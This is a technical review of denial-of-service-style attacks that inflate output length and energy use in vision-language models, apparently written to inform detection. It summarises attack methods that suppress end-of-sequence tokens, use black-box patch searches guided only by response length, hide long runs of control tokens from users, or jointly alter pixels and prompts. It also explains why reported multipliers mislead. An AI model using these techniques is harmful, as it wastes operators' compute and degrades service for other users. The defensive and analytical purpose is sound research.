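# Detecting inputs that inflate output length or computation cost in generative multimodal models

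## How generation length determines computation cost

Generative multimodal models take an image, video or sound recording together with a text request and reply in text. Examples include captioning tools for people with impaired sight and assistants that answer questions about photographs. Every reply uses computing time and electricity, and the amount varies between requests because the length of the reply depends on what the model generates as it goes. Attackers can exploit this variation with a *cost-inflating input*, which is an image, video or prompt made to cause much more computation than an ordinary input to the same model and task. Researchers also use the terms sponge examples, energy-latency attacks and resource-exhaustion attacks.

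Most of these attacks lengthen the output, so the first thing to establish is what a longer output costs.

### From a picture to an answer

*A Matter of Stages* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a vision-language model that is given a photograph of a cat and the question "What animal?" The model handles this input in three stages.

The image encoder runs first, cutting the picture into square patches and turning each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A small network then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which the language model can process alongside the question's text tokens (words or fragments of words). The number of visual tokens depends on the model's design. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model InternVL3 produces 265 visual tokens whatever the size of the picture, while Qwen2-VL produces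 73 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,033 for one of 896 by 896.

In the next step, *prefill*, the language model processes all the visual and text tokens in one parallel pass and produces the first token of the answer.

The remaining tokens come from *autoregressive decoding*. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, and appends it to the sequence used in the next step. Generation stops when the model selects the *end-of-sequence (EOS) token* or reaches the *generation cap*, the maximum number of tokens that the service allows for one request. Labeling a photograph "Cat" takes two or three steps, including the one for EOS, while describing the same photograph may take several hundred.

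Operators have reason to set the cap well above the usual output length, since a low cap cuts off legitimate answers. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. An attacker can exploit this gap by inflating outputs beyond their usual length, up to the cap.

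### The cache and the cost formula

Each decoding step depends on all the tokens before it. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. The layer compares a new token against the keys of all earlier tokens and gives it a weighted mixture of their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model keeps them in memory in the *key-value cache*. Prefill builds this cache, and every decoding step extends it by one token. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole sequence at each step.

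Even with the cache, decoding takes longer per token than prefill because the processor must load all the model weights from memory for each output token, whereas prefill spreads one such load over all the input tokens. As a result, according to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill is limited by arithmetic speed, while in decoding the processor spends most of its time waiting for weights and cache entries. When Zhan and colleagues measured the difference on a laptop graphics processor, one output token took 11 to 39 times as long as one input token, depending on the model.

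This gives a simple formula for the time a request takes:

T ≈ F + d × N_out, where F = p × N_in + b

N_in and N_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, p and d are the times per input and output token, and b is a fixed overhead. For the one-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, Zhan and colleagues fitted p = 0.28 ms, d = 3.14 ms and b = 178 ms. For a 300-token input, F, the time that does not depend on output length, is therefore about 0.26 seconds. A 10-token answer adds 0.03 seconds, a 400-token answer adds 1.26 seconds, and a 2,000-token answer would add 6.3 seconds.

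Energy use was nearly proportional to running time, because average power for a given model and device stayed within 5% regardless of the image or prompt. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and other devices, the same model used 291 joules when the prompt asked for a description and the answers averaged 398 tokens. When the prompt asked for one word about the same images, the answers averaged 3 tokens and the model used 28 joules.

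Length differed by a factor of 133 in that comparison and energy by a factor of about 10. The fixed part accounts for the difference. If an attack lengthens an output from L to L′, cost rises by

(F + d × L′) / (F + d × L)

which is always less than L′/L and approaches it only when the ordinary answer is already long enough to outweigh F. A headline figure for length inflation thus overstates the inflation of cost, sometimes by a lot. The cap adds a ceiling of its own: L′ cannot exceed it. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack runs all the way to the limit, the reported factor mostly reflects the ratio of cap to ordinary length, which the operator chose.

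### How straight the line is

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, found that energy and response time both rose approximately linearly with output length. Their averages for MiniGPT-4 roughly fit this pattern. Ordinary images led to captions of about 45 tokens at 7.3 joules per token, and adversarial images to captions of about 321 tokens at 6.6 joules per token. Energy per token fell only slightly, as one would expect if a fixed amount of energy were spread over more tokens. With BLIP, a much smaller model, however, energy per token rose from 0.95 to 1.28 joules. For text-only models, *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that output length explained 99.9% of the variation in energy when input length stayed fixed.

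Output length determines a smaller share of the total computation when prefill, which doesn't depend on output length, is large. *Modality Inflation* (2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision turned its visual input into 3,715 tokens, all of which it has to process during prefill. In the Jetson measurements, Qwen2.5-VL-3B used 265 of 492 joules on prefill when the images measured 896 by 896 pixels. Output length still drives the variation between requests with the same input size.

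The other is the cache. As the output grows, each step has more keys and values to load. If every cached token adds a small amount e to the cost of a step, then N output tokens cost roughly

d × N + e × (N_in × N + N²/2)

and the last term grows with the square of the length. For a single request e hardly matters. A seven-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights loads about 14 gigabytes per step, while a thousand cached tokens in a model such as LLaVA-1.5-7B occupy about half a gigabyte. Servers, however, process many requests in one batch. One load of the weights then serves all of them, but each request needs its own cache. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) accordingly treats decoding cost as growing with output length and also with the accumulated cache, which depends on batch size and context length.

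Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the effect on data-center hardware. They ran the text model Qwen 3 32B on ordinary conversation, where answers averaged 627 tokens, and on reasoning problems, where they averaged 7,035. At the same batch size of 128, each token used 0.209 joules in conversation and 0.312 in reasoning. The longer outputs also filled the memory, limiting the server to 128 requests at once instead of 512. Altogether, an 11-fold increase in length came with a 23-fold increase in energy per response. The linear formula is good enough for outputs of a few hundred tokens, but it gives too low an estimate for outputs in the thousands on a busy server.

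Image generators are less exposed to this kind of attack because most run a preset number of refinement steps and have no EOS token for an attacker to delay. The models that Chung and colleagues tested used 20 to 50 steps.

### From sponge examples to verbose images

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack. The paper gives two reasons why inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy. The first is that some chips skip multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network requires more computation. The second is the number of tokens. The word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens in a common English vocabulary, and a single typing error turns it into seven. Inputs that split into many tokens and also lead to long outputs increased the energy use of some translation models about 30-fold. A 50-character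 input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

Image classifiers proved much harder to slow down. They resize every picture to one format and run a fixed computation on it, and attacks increased their energy use by 1 to 3%. Images became an effective means of attack only against models that generate text.

*NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) attacked image-captioning models by altering photographs too slightly for people to notice, which lowered the probability of the EOS token throughout the caption. The longest caption in the training data had 53 tokens, and output was capped at 60. In the worst case, the number of decoding steps rose by 484%. Response time on a graphics processor rose less in the same setting, by 290%, as expected given the encoder's fixed running time. The captions also became nearly worthless, as their overlap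 with human reference captions fell by 69 to 100%. Anyone who examines the output can therefore notice such an attack, but only after the computation has taken place.

Gao and colleagues extended the idea to large vision-language models with a method called verbose images. These models usually draw each token at random from the computed probabilities, so the same image can produce different text on each run, and an attack cannot rely on particular output tokens appearing. Verbose images still suppress EOS, but they also make the model less certain about each next token and make its internal representations of the tokens more varied. They increased output length about eightfold on average across four models. The main experiments assumed full access to the model's parameters. *ChronoPatch* (2026) does not need that access and uses only the length of completed responses as feedback, which an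 ordinary customer of a service can observe.

The result resembles a denial-of-service attack, but the attacker doesn't need to flood a server with requests. Operators counter flooding by limiting the number and size of requests. An input that inflates computation can pass both limits because it can arrive as one well-formed request of normal size. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks on algorithms, in which a short string triggers the slowest path through a search routine. Shumailov and colleagues had already concluded that limiting the rate of queries does not protect a service when the attacker can increase the computation each query requires.

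### Routes into the model

The most studied way to lengthen a vision-language model's output is to perturb the input image. The perturbation may be a faint pattern over the whole image or, as in *ChronoPatch*, a patch that covers part of it.

*VidDoS* (2026) argues that video is harder to attack because video models combine information across frames, which tends to filter out a disturbance confined to single frames, and because a live stream leaves no time to compute a new perturbation for each clip. Its attack uses one patch that works across many videos.

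An attacker can increase computation with a text prompt alone, either by submitting it directly or by hiding it in a document that the system later retrieves. Some prompts lengthen hidden reasoning or chains of tool calls rather than the visible answer.

Text can also reach a model through the camera. If the model can read writing in images, a sign or label placed in a scene may affect it much as a typed prompt would, and whoever placed it needs no access to the image file. A test that looks for unnatural pixel patterns would miss such text, because a photograph of a real sign contains none.

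### Measuring a detector

Defenders can look for these inputs with an *input detector*, which examines the request before generation starts, or a *generation monitor*, which examines tokens or internal values during generation. The same measures of accuracy apply to both.

The *true positive rate* is the share of cost-inflating requests that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of ordinary requests that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are cost-inflating. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it is low whenever either is low. The table shows the results of one imaginary detector on two sets of 10,000 requests.

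| | 100 cost-inflating requests | 5,000 cost-inflating requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-inflating, flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Cost-inflating, missed | 10 | 500 |
| Ordinary, flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Ordinary, passed | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 94.7% |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

The detector performs equally well in both columns, with the same two rates, but its precision and F1 differ because they depend on how common attacks are. The test set on the right, where half the inputs are attacks, gives a high F1 that would not carry over to a service where one request in a hundred is an attack. In such a service, more than five out of six alarms would concern ordinary users.

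## Output lengths measured on ordinary and adversarial inputs

Output length can help detect an attack only if the attack moves it well outside the model's ordinary range. To measure the change, researchers usually have a model describe a set of photographs, then alter the photographs and have the same model describe them again under the same settings. Each photograph appears in both conditions, so differences in subject matter cannot explain a change in length.

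### Verbose images on four models

Most later papers use the verbose-image experiments of Gao and colleagues as their reference. The team drew 1,000 photographs at random from each of two public collections, MS-COCO (everyday scenes) and ImageNet (for object recognition). Four open models from 2022 and 2023 described each photograph in at most 512 tokens. The attack could change each color value of a pixel by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit called the *perturbation budget*. The models used nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable candidates, here those that together hold 90% of the probability. The team averaged three runs.

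The table gives the average lengths on MS-COCO in tokens, with standard deviations (SD) in the last two columns.

| Model | Ordinary images | Random noise | Verbose images | Ratio, verbose to ordinary | SD, ordinary | SD, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 10.0 | 318.7 | 31.8 | 2.0 | 207.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 226.7 | 25.7 | 3.3 | 170.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 62.8 | 140.4 | 2.2 | 19.9 | 56.5 |
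| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 321.4 | 7.1 | 47.5 | 223.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a 7.87-fold increase, is the average of the four verbose lengths (252 tokens) divided by the average of the four ordinary lengths (32 tokens). This weights each model's ratio by its ordinary length, so InstructBLIP, which had the smallest increase, gets half of the weight, and BLIP, which had the largest, gets only 8%. A plain average of the four ratios would be 16.7. Neither number describes a typical model, since the individual ratios range from 2.2 to 31.8, and from 2.4 to 30.9 on ImageNet.

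On adversarial inputs, BLIP and MiniGPT-4 both produced about 320 tokens. The ratio of adversarial to ordinary length is more than four times as high for BLIP because it normally writes a ten-token caption, while MiniGPT-4 writes a short paragraph. The number of added tokens, which determines the added decoding time, was similar for BLIP (309) and MiniGPT-4 (276), but only 77 for InstructBLIP.

The noise column is a control, included because any change to a picture might lengthen a model's output. Gao and colleagues added random noise within the same budget of 8 steps. On MS-COCO, the average length stayed within about one token of the ordinary value for every model. The largest change came from MiniGPT-4 on ImageNet, where noise raised the average from 41 to 48 tokens and the attack raised it to 321. The lengthening therefore depends on the specific pattern the attacker computes. *ChronoPatch*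 adds a control closer to everyday use, in which JPEG compression and Gaussian noise changed average lengths by −8% to +12% across four models and two datasets. An operator who sees a tenfold increase can be fairly confident that noise or compression did not cause it.

### Two peaks in the length distribution

Few individual outputs for verbose images are close to the average length. BLIP's outputs averaged 319 tokens, with a standard deviation of 208. If every output had either 10 or 512 tokens, the standard deviation at that average would be 244. The measured value is not far below that maximum, so many outputs must be much longer or shorter than the average. Gao and colleagues plotted the lengths and found two peaks for all four models, one among long outputs and one among short ones.

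They read through the short outputs and found two main causes. With BLIP and BLIP-2, the attack had often failed, and the model wrote a caption of normal length. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which were both trained to follow instructions, often responded to the altered image with an apology and a statement that they could not describe the picture. Such a refusal is a failure for the user but uses very little of the operator's compute.

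*An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) retested verbose images with a higher cap of 1,024 tokens, and its results show the split more clearly. The test used 100 MS-COCO photographs and greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. On LLaVA-1.5, which Gao and colleagues had not tested, verbose images gave an average of 519 tokens, and 42 of the 100 outputs exceeded 1,000. The other 58 must then have averaged between 153 and 169 tokens, not far above the ordinary average of 108, so on this model the attack mostly either pushed outputs close to the cap or had little effect.

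A detector that tests output length will not flag altered images that produce short outputs. A study that labels every altered image as an attack will count these as misses, even though few of them take much more computation than an ordinary request.

### Attacks that reach the cap

Newer attacks fail less often. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, EOS is much more probable after a punctuation mark than after an adjective or a progressive verb. The attack therefore concentrates on suppressing EOS where the text would normally stop, whereas verbose images suppress it equally at every position. LingoLoop also shrinks the internal vectors that represent the output tokens, because the team had found that small, uniform vectors accompany repetitive text.

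They tested four models on 200 photographs from each of the same two collections, with greedy decoding, a cap of 1,024 tokens and the same budget of 8 steps. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 67 tokens on ordinary MS-COCO images and 1,020 on adversarial ones, so nearly every adversarial output must have come close to the cap. Response time rose from 2.2 to 32.9 seconds and energy from 430 to 7,091 joules. (The paper's running text gives the seconds as joules, but its table has the right units.) The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 798 tokens on the adversarial images. InternVL3-8B averaged 554, so at most 54% of its outputs can have reached the cap. Random noise again had almost no effect. On MS-COCO, it left all four models' averages within two tokens of those for ordinary images.

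A further test on 100 images indicates that most of the extra length comes from delaying EOS, as in the older attacks, and that the push toward repetition mainly extends outputs that would still have ended early. Suppressing EOS equally everywhere gave an average of 844 tokens, and concentrating the suppression on likely end points raised it to 927. Shrinking the vectors without suppressing EOS gave only 562. The complete method, which also smooths its updates from step to step, reached 1,024 on every image.

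Luo and colleagues' own attack needs access only to the parameters of the image encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model. It alters an image so that the resulting visual tokens resemble a text already known to produce very long answers. Three of their four models generated exactly 1,024 tokens for all 100 images, and the fourth, InstructBLIP, did so for 99.

The paper reports these results as increases of 121.9 times for BLIP-2, 87.2 for InstructBLIP, 9.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5 for Qwen2-VL. Nearly every output ended at the cap, so the ratios mostly reflect how long each model's outputs are on ordinary inputs, as Gu and colleagues warned. The attack worked equally well on BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL, but their ratios differ nineteenfold because their ordinary outputs were 8.4 and 158 tokens long.

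### Attacks guided only by response length

*ChronoPatch* replaces up to 5% of the image area with small patches and searches for patches that lead to longer answers, using only response length as feedback. The main experiments used 1,000 images per dataset and greedy decoding, with output capped at 512 tokens for BLIP-Large and 1,024 for the other models.

InternVL3-8B averaged 1,022 tokens on the altered MS-COCO images, up from about 244. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from about 403 to 938. These increases, 4.2-fold and 2.3-fold, are smaller than the older ones, but they are close to the most the cap allowed (4.2-fold and 2.5-fold) because the two models' ordinary answers were already long. Two other models were much more resistant. LLaVA-1.5's answers grew by 45%, to 185 tokens. BLIP-Large's grew from roughly 23 tokens to 30, an increase of about 32%, although the paper's table lists 48%.

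The paper also tried cruder searches on Qwen3-VL-8B. One was random search, which tries patches without refining them and keeps whichever gives the longest answer. With random search, answers reached the cap on 63% of images and averaged 730 tokens, while the full method reached the cap on 96%. In the noise control, one random disturbance left the length almost unchanged, but an attacker who can try hundreds of patches and keep the best can often succeed without a sophisticated search. Patches also replace part of the picture, so they are a much stronger disturbance than noise of 8 steps.

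The search took more queries on larger models. Within the Qwen3-VL family, it needed an average of 312 to reach the cap on the 2-billion-parameter version and 1,093 on the 32-billion-parameter version. The final increase in output length was 183% on the smaller model and 110% on the larger one. The attacker sends all these queries to the model before the image is finished, and many of them produce unusually long answers.

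### Invisible tokens and altered prompts

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows which prompt will accompany the image. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who posts altered images online, where other people find them and submit them with their own questions. The images are designed to make the model produce a normal answer followed by a long run of control tokens, which chat interfaces usually remove before displaying the text.

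To test this, the team had GPT-4o write 60 questions for each of 10 MS-COCO images, computed the alteration with 40 of each image's questions and measured output lengths on the other 20. The output cap was 2,048 tokens. With the alteration, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average output rose from 80 tokens to 1,543, of which the user would see 160. Gemma3-4B went from 212 to 1,495, with 298 visible. MiMo-VL, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went from 324 to 1,831, with 468 visible. The cap was reached by 72% of outputs for Qwen2.5-VL, 68% for Gemma3 and 84% for MiMo-VL. Here too the output lengths fall into two groups, since the Qwen2.5-VL outputs that stopped before the cap averaged only about 240 tokens.

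These results come from only ten pictures, which is a narrow base however many questions go with each. The perturbation budget was also large, at 64 steps, eight times the usual limit, although Zhang and colleagues applied it after the model's image preprocessing and report that the pictures still looked nearly unchanged. At 8 steps, Qwen2.5-VL's outputs averaged 164 tokens and none reached the cap.

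When the attacker is the user, they can alter the prompt as well as the image. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered both in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*. They tested five models on 1,000 images from each of MS-COCO and ImageNet and repeated the experiment with three random samples. They used a budget of 8 steps, nucleus sampling and a cap of 512 tokens. On MS-COCO, output length rose from 80 words to 441 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 86 to 369 for LLaVA-NeXT, and from 8 to 373 for BLIP-2.

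A longer prompt might lengthen the answer without any attack, so in addition to the noise control, Ni and colleagues tested a neutral 200-word prompt asking for a description. The attack prompt was limited to the same length. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the neutral prompt multiplied response time by at most 2.4 and the attack by at least 4.1, so prompt length explains at most part of the effect. On Qwen2.5-VL, altering only the image multiplied energy use by 3.9, altering only the prompt by 3.4, and altering both by 5.8.

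The paper states that only 5.6% of the final runs reached the cap, which would set this attack apart from those that run until the operator's limit stops them. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average output of 441 words, because a cap of 512 tokens allows at most 1.16 tokens per word at that length, and English text usually takes more. The attack clearly lengthens outputs, but token counts are needed to confirm what share reached the cap.

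### Images computed on a different model

Most of these experiments attack the same model that was used to compute the altered image. An attacker who cannot compute the image on the target model may use an open model instead, but the results vary greatly. In tests by Gao and colleagues, images made for BLIP-2 led MiniGPT-4 to generate 297 tokens on MS-COCO, nearly as many as with images made for MiniGPT-4 itself. The same BLIP-2 images increased BLIP's output only from 10 tokens to 15.

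Hidden Tail hardly transferred to other models. Zhang and colleagues submitted images made for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to five other models, including a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, and no output reached the cap. They suspect that the attack depends on how one model handles its control tokens. The joint attack on image and prompt transferred much better. Ni and colleagues tried all 20 pairings of a source model with a different target, and output length rose 5.2-fold on average over the two datasets. This may be partly because any of these models can read the attack prompt, whereas a pixel pattern depends on one model's image encoder. The effect on commercial services was much smaller.

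### Why the multipliers cannot be ranked

An attack with a published factor of 122 is not necessarily stronger than one with a factor of 4. Results for verbose images show the problem with comparing published factors, because four papers tested that attack on the same model, InstructBLIP, with MS-COCO photographs and the same budget of 8 steps.

| Study | Cap (tokens) | Decoding | Ordinary length | Length with verbose images | Ratio |
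|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 512 | nucleus sampling | 64 | 140 | 2.2 |
| Ni and colleagues | 512 | nucleus sampling | 50 words | 130 words | 2.6 |
| Fu and colleagues | 1,024 | greedy | 86 | 332 | 3.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | 1,024 | greedy | 12 | 1,004 | 86.3 |

Across papers, the factor by which the same attack lengthens the same model's output ranges from 2.2 to 86. Part of the spread comes from output lengths on ordinary inputs, which depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Luo and colleagues also let the attack adjust each image for 5,000 steps, whereas Gao and colleagues had used 1,000 and Fu and colleagues 300.

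The decoding method also affects output length. When Gao and colleagues changed only the decoding method on BLIP-2, verbose images produced 227 tokens with nucleus sampling, 324 with greedy decoding and 437 with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in parallel and returns the most probable. Captions for ordinary images stayed between 8 and 10 tokens with all three methods. On Qwen2.5-VL, Hidden Tail also produced longer outputs with greedy decoding (1,543 tokens) than with nucleus sampling (1,076). Many papers use greedy decoding because it makes results reproducible, but attack outputs may be shorter than these papers report on services that sample their tokens.

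The perturbation budget has a similar effect. BLIP-2's outputs on verbose images averaged 92 tokens with a budget of 2 steps and 287 with a budget of 32. *ChronoPatch* restricted verbose images to altering 5% of the picture, to match its own attack, and BLIP-Large's captions grew by only 4%. The original verbose images, which could alter the whole picture, lengthened a smaller BLIP model's captions 32-fold. The ratio also depends on the task. BLIP-2's outputs grew 26-fold for captions and 42-fold, from 6 to 272 tokens, for questions about images. Doubling the output cap alone raised BLIP-2's average from 227 to 418 tokens.

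Ranking attacks by the ratio of adversarial to ordinary output length can give a different order than ranking them by adversarial output length alone. On InternVL3-8B, LingoLoop has the higher ratio, 7.3 against 4.2 for *ChronoPatch*, but *ChronoPatch* produced 1,022 tokens and LingoLoop 554. Both studies used the same cap and greedy decoding, but InternVL3's ordinary answers averaged 76 tokens in the LingoLoop study and 244 in the *ChronoPatch* study.

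Comparisons within a single paper are safer because the images, prompt, cap and decoding are the same for every attack, but they still tend to favor the new method. Fu and colleagues gave verbose images 300 steps, less than a third of the number used in the original study. They chose 300 because their own attack levels off by then. Ni and colleagues measured the computation used by every image and prompt pair their search produced and kept the pair that used the most, but the competing attacks had no such selection step. These comparisons support the claim that attacks have become more reliable since 2024, but they don't establish by how much.

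## What sets a model's ordinary output length

Models differ about 45-fold in how much they write when describing unaltered MS-COCO photographs. The table gives average output lengths from three studies.

| Model | Language model inside | Prompt | Decoding | Average tokens | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | small text decoder | none | nucleus sampling | 10 | Gao and colleagues |
| BLIP-2 | OPT-2.7B | none | nucleus sampling | 9 | Gao and colleagues |
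| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-7B | "What is the content of this image?" | nucleus sampling | 45 | Gao and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-7B | "What is the content of this image?" | nucleus sampling | 64 | Gao and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-7B | "What is the content of this image?" | greedy | 86 | Fu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | "What is shown in this image?" | greedy | 67 | Fu and colleagues |
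| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | "What is shown in this image?" | greedy | 89 | Fu and colleagues |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | "What is shown in this image?" | greedy | 76 | Fu and colleagues |
| BLIP-Large | small text decoder | equivalent instructions for all models | greedy | 23 | *ChronoPatch* |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | equivalent instructions for all models | greedy | 127 | *ChronoPatch* |
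| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | equivalent instructions for all models | greedy | 244 | *ChronoPatch* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | equivalent instructions for all models | greedy | 403 | *ChronoPatch* |

The ordinary lengths for *ChronoPatch* are calculated from its lengths under attack and percentage increases. For Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, 938 / 2.325 is about 403. *ChronoPatch* directly gives an ordinary average of 407 for the same model on Flickr30K, another collection of everyday photographs.

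These averages summarize each model's *baseline length*, the distribution of its output lengths on ordinary inputs for a given prompt and decoding setting. Newer models mostly write more than older ones, but they also have different language models, training data, prompts and sizes, so we cannot tell from the table alone which difference matters. Gao and colleagues conjectured that architecture, training and parameter count affected how much their attack lengthened each model's outputs, but this concerned growth under attack rather than ordinary length. Separating the causes requires comparisons that change one factor and keep the rest the same.

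### The language model and the connector

Models built on the same language model can still differ considerably in both the average and the spread of their output lengths, as two pairs in the table show. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B both build on Qwen2.5-7B, and Fu and colleagues asked both the same question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outputs were 16% longer on MS-COCO and 27% longer on ImageNet. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both build on Vicuna-7B, a language model tuned for chat. InstructBLIP's outputs were 41% longer on average, but MiniGPT-4's varied more in length, with a standard deviation of 48 tokens against 20 for InstructBLIP.

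*Prismatic VLMs* (2024) comes closer to a controlled test. It trained a vision-language model on top of Llama-2, which was trained only to predict the next token of general text, and again on top of Vicuna v1.5, a variant of Llama-2 tuned for conversation. The Vicuna version was more verbose, less specific and more prone to describing things that weren't in the picture, though benchmark scores did not differ significantly. Verbosity can therefore carry over from the language model. The comparison is based on reading sample answers rather than counting tokens, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

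Larger models in the same family also tend to write more. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 67 tokens with 3 billion parameters, 89 with 7 billion, and between 191 and 195 with 32 billion. *ChronoPatch* capped output at 1,024 tokens, so the 183% increase for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL implies that it ordinarily averaged fewer than 363 tokens, compared with 403 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Models of different sizes may also have been trained differently, so these figures do not establish that size itself is the cause.

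The connector, the module that turns the image encoder's output into visual tokens, is a less certain influence on output length. InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses the image into fewer tokens. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows InstructBLIP answering only "yes" when a user asked whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation.

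Liu and colleagues offer two reasons for InstructBLIP's ordinary output length. First, its training data mixed long answers with very short ones, and the prompts did not make clear which kind the user wanted. Second, instruction tuning changed only the Q-Former, not the language model. The visual tokens would then have to signal whether the answer should be long or short, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the Q-Former is too small to do this properly. They did not test that suspicion separately, and when they replaced the connector in their own model, LLaVA, they reported benchmark scores but no output lengths. MiniGPT-4 also uses a Q-Former, but its baseline output length differs from InstructBLIP's.

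### Caption training and instruction tuning

The evidence that training affects output length is stronger. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) describes the usual two stages of training. A model first learns to match images with text from a large collection of pairs, and is then trained on requests about images with good answers, which is called visual instruction tuning. After the first stage alone, models typically produce only a series of short descriptive phrases. They give longer answers after the second stage, although the architecture has not changed.

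A model trained only on captions also responds little to what the user asks for, and its baseline output length is short and stable. *Correlating instruction-tuning (in multimodal models) with vision-language processing (in the brain)* (2025) gave BLIP-2 instructions for a range of tasks, and the outputs resembled captions whatever the instruction. In tests by Gao and colleagues, BLIP-2 averaged 8.8 tokens for captions, 6.4 for questions about images and 5.7 for visual reasoning.

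Whether instruction tuning lengthens answers depends on the training examples. To let LLaVA-1.5 give both short and long answers, Liu and colleagues added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to the short-answer questions in its training data. In their example, a question about the color of a man's shirt produced a full sentence without this addition and "Yellow" with it. They obtained that example before visual instruction tuning, so the language model could apparently follow the request already. By contrast, *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no explicit instructions about output format in LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the set of instructions made for the original LLaVA.

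### Preference training

Many developers then train the model on preferences between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested this on Tülu 2, a family of text models, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO made the answers longer and more likely to win comparisons with another model's answers. Part of the improvement came from length. For the smallest model, the win rate rose by 4.7 percentage points on the standard test but only 3.2 on a version that controls for length.

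There are two explanations for the lengthening. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the common one, which is that most preferred answers in the training data are much longer than the rejected ones. This happens because developers often choose the preferred answer using a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and many reward models give long answers higher scores.

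*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) finds a cause in the objective itself. DPO implicitly scores an answer y as

r(y) = β × Σ log [π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)]

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to token y_t, π_ref is the probability from a fixed earlier copy, β is a constant, and the sum runs over all tokens in the answer. A longer answer has more terms in its sum, so two scores can differ partly because the answers differ in length. The proposed correction compares equal numbers of tokens sampled from each answer. The two explanations are compatible, and both may apply to the same model.

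Preference training can also shorten answers, depending on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had solutions to math problems rewritten to be at least two to three times as long, and measured how often reward models chose a correct solution over an incorrect one. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, did so in 84% of cases when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. A newer reward model from AllenAI did so in 56% of cases when the correct solution was verbose and 81% when it was concise. Training with the DeBERTa model would tend to lengthen answers, while training with the AllenAI model might shorten them. Developers can also correct for length directly, commonly with length penalties, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

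All these measurements come from text models. A similar effect is plausible in vision-language models, which often go through similar training. However, preference training does not always produce long answers. InternVL3's developers used a form of it to improve reasoning, and Fu and colleagues measured an average of only 76 tokens in the model's answers.

### Reasoning training

Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering can produce much longer outputs. Chung and colleagues found that problem solving took about ten times as many output tokens as conversation across the text models they tested. The 11-fold gap mentioned earlier came from Qwen 3 32B, which can run with or without reasoning. The task changed along with the reasoning mode, so this comparison can't be used to tell how much of the increase came from reasoning.

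In the Hidden Tail experiments, the vision-language reasoning model MiMo-VL produced four times as much text on ordinary images as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. This is consistent with reasoning models producing longer output, but the two models were developed separately and differ in other ways too.

### Prompt, task and picture

The prompt's effect is much easier to establish, because researchers can change the prompt without changing the model. In an example from Gao and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 produced 10 tokens when asked to describe a picture in one sentence and 223 when asked to describe the same picture in detail. The gap was even larger in the earlier comparison of descriptions with one-word answers on InternVL3-1B, averaged over 40 images.

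Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect output length. Fu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100 ordinary photographs with different prompts, some unrelated to the picture.

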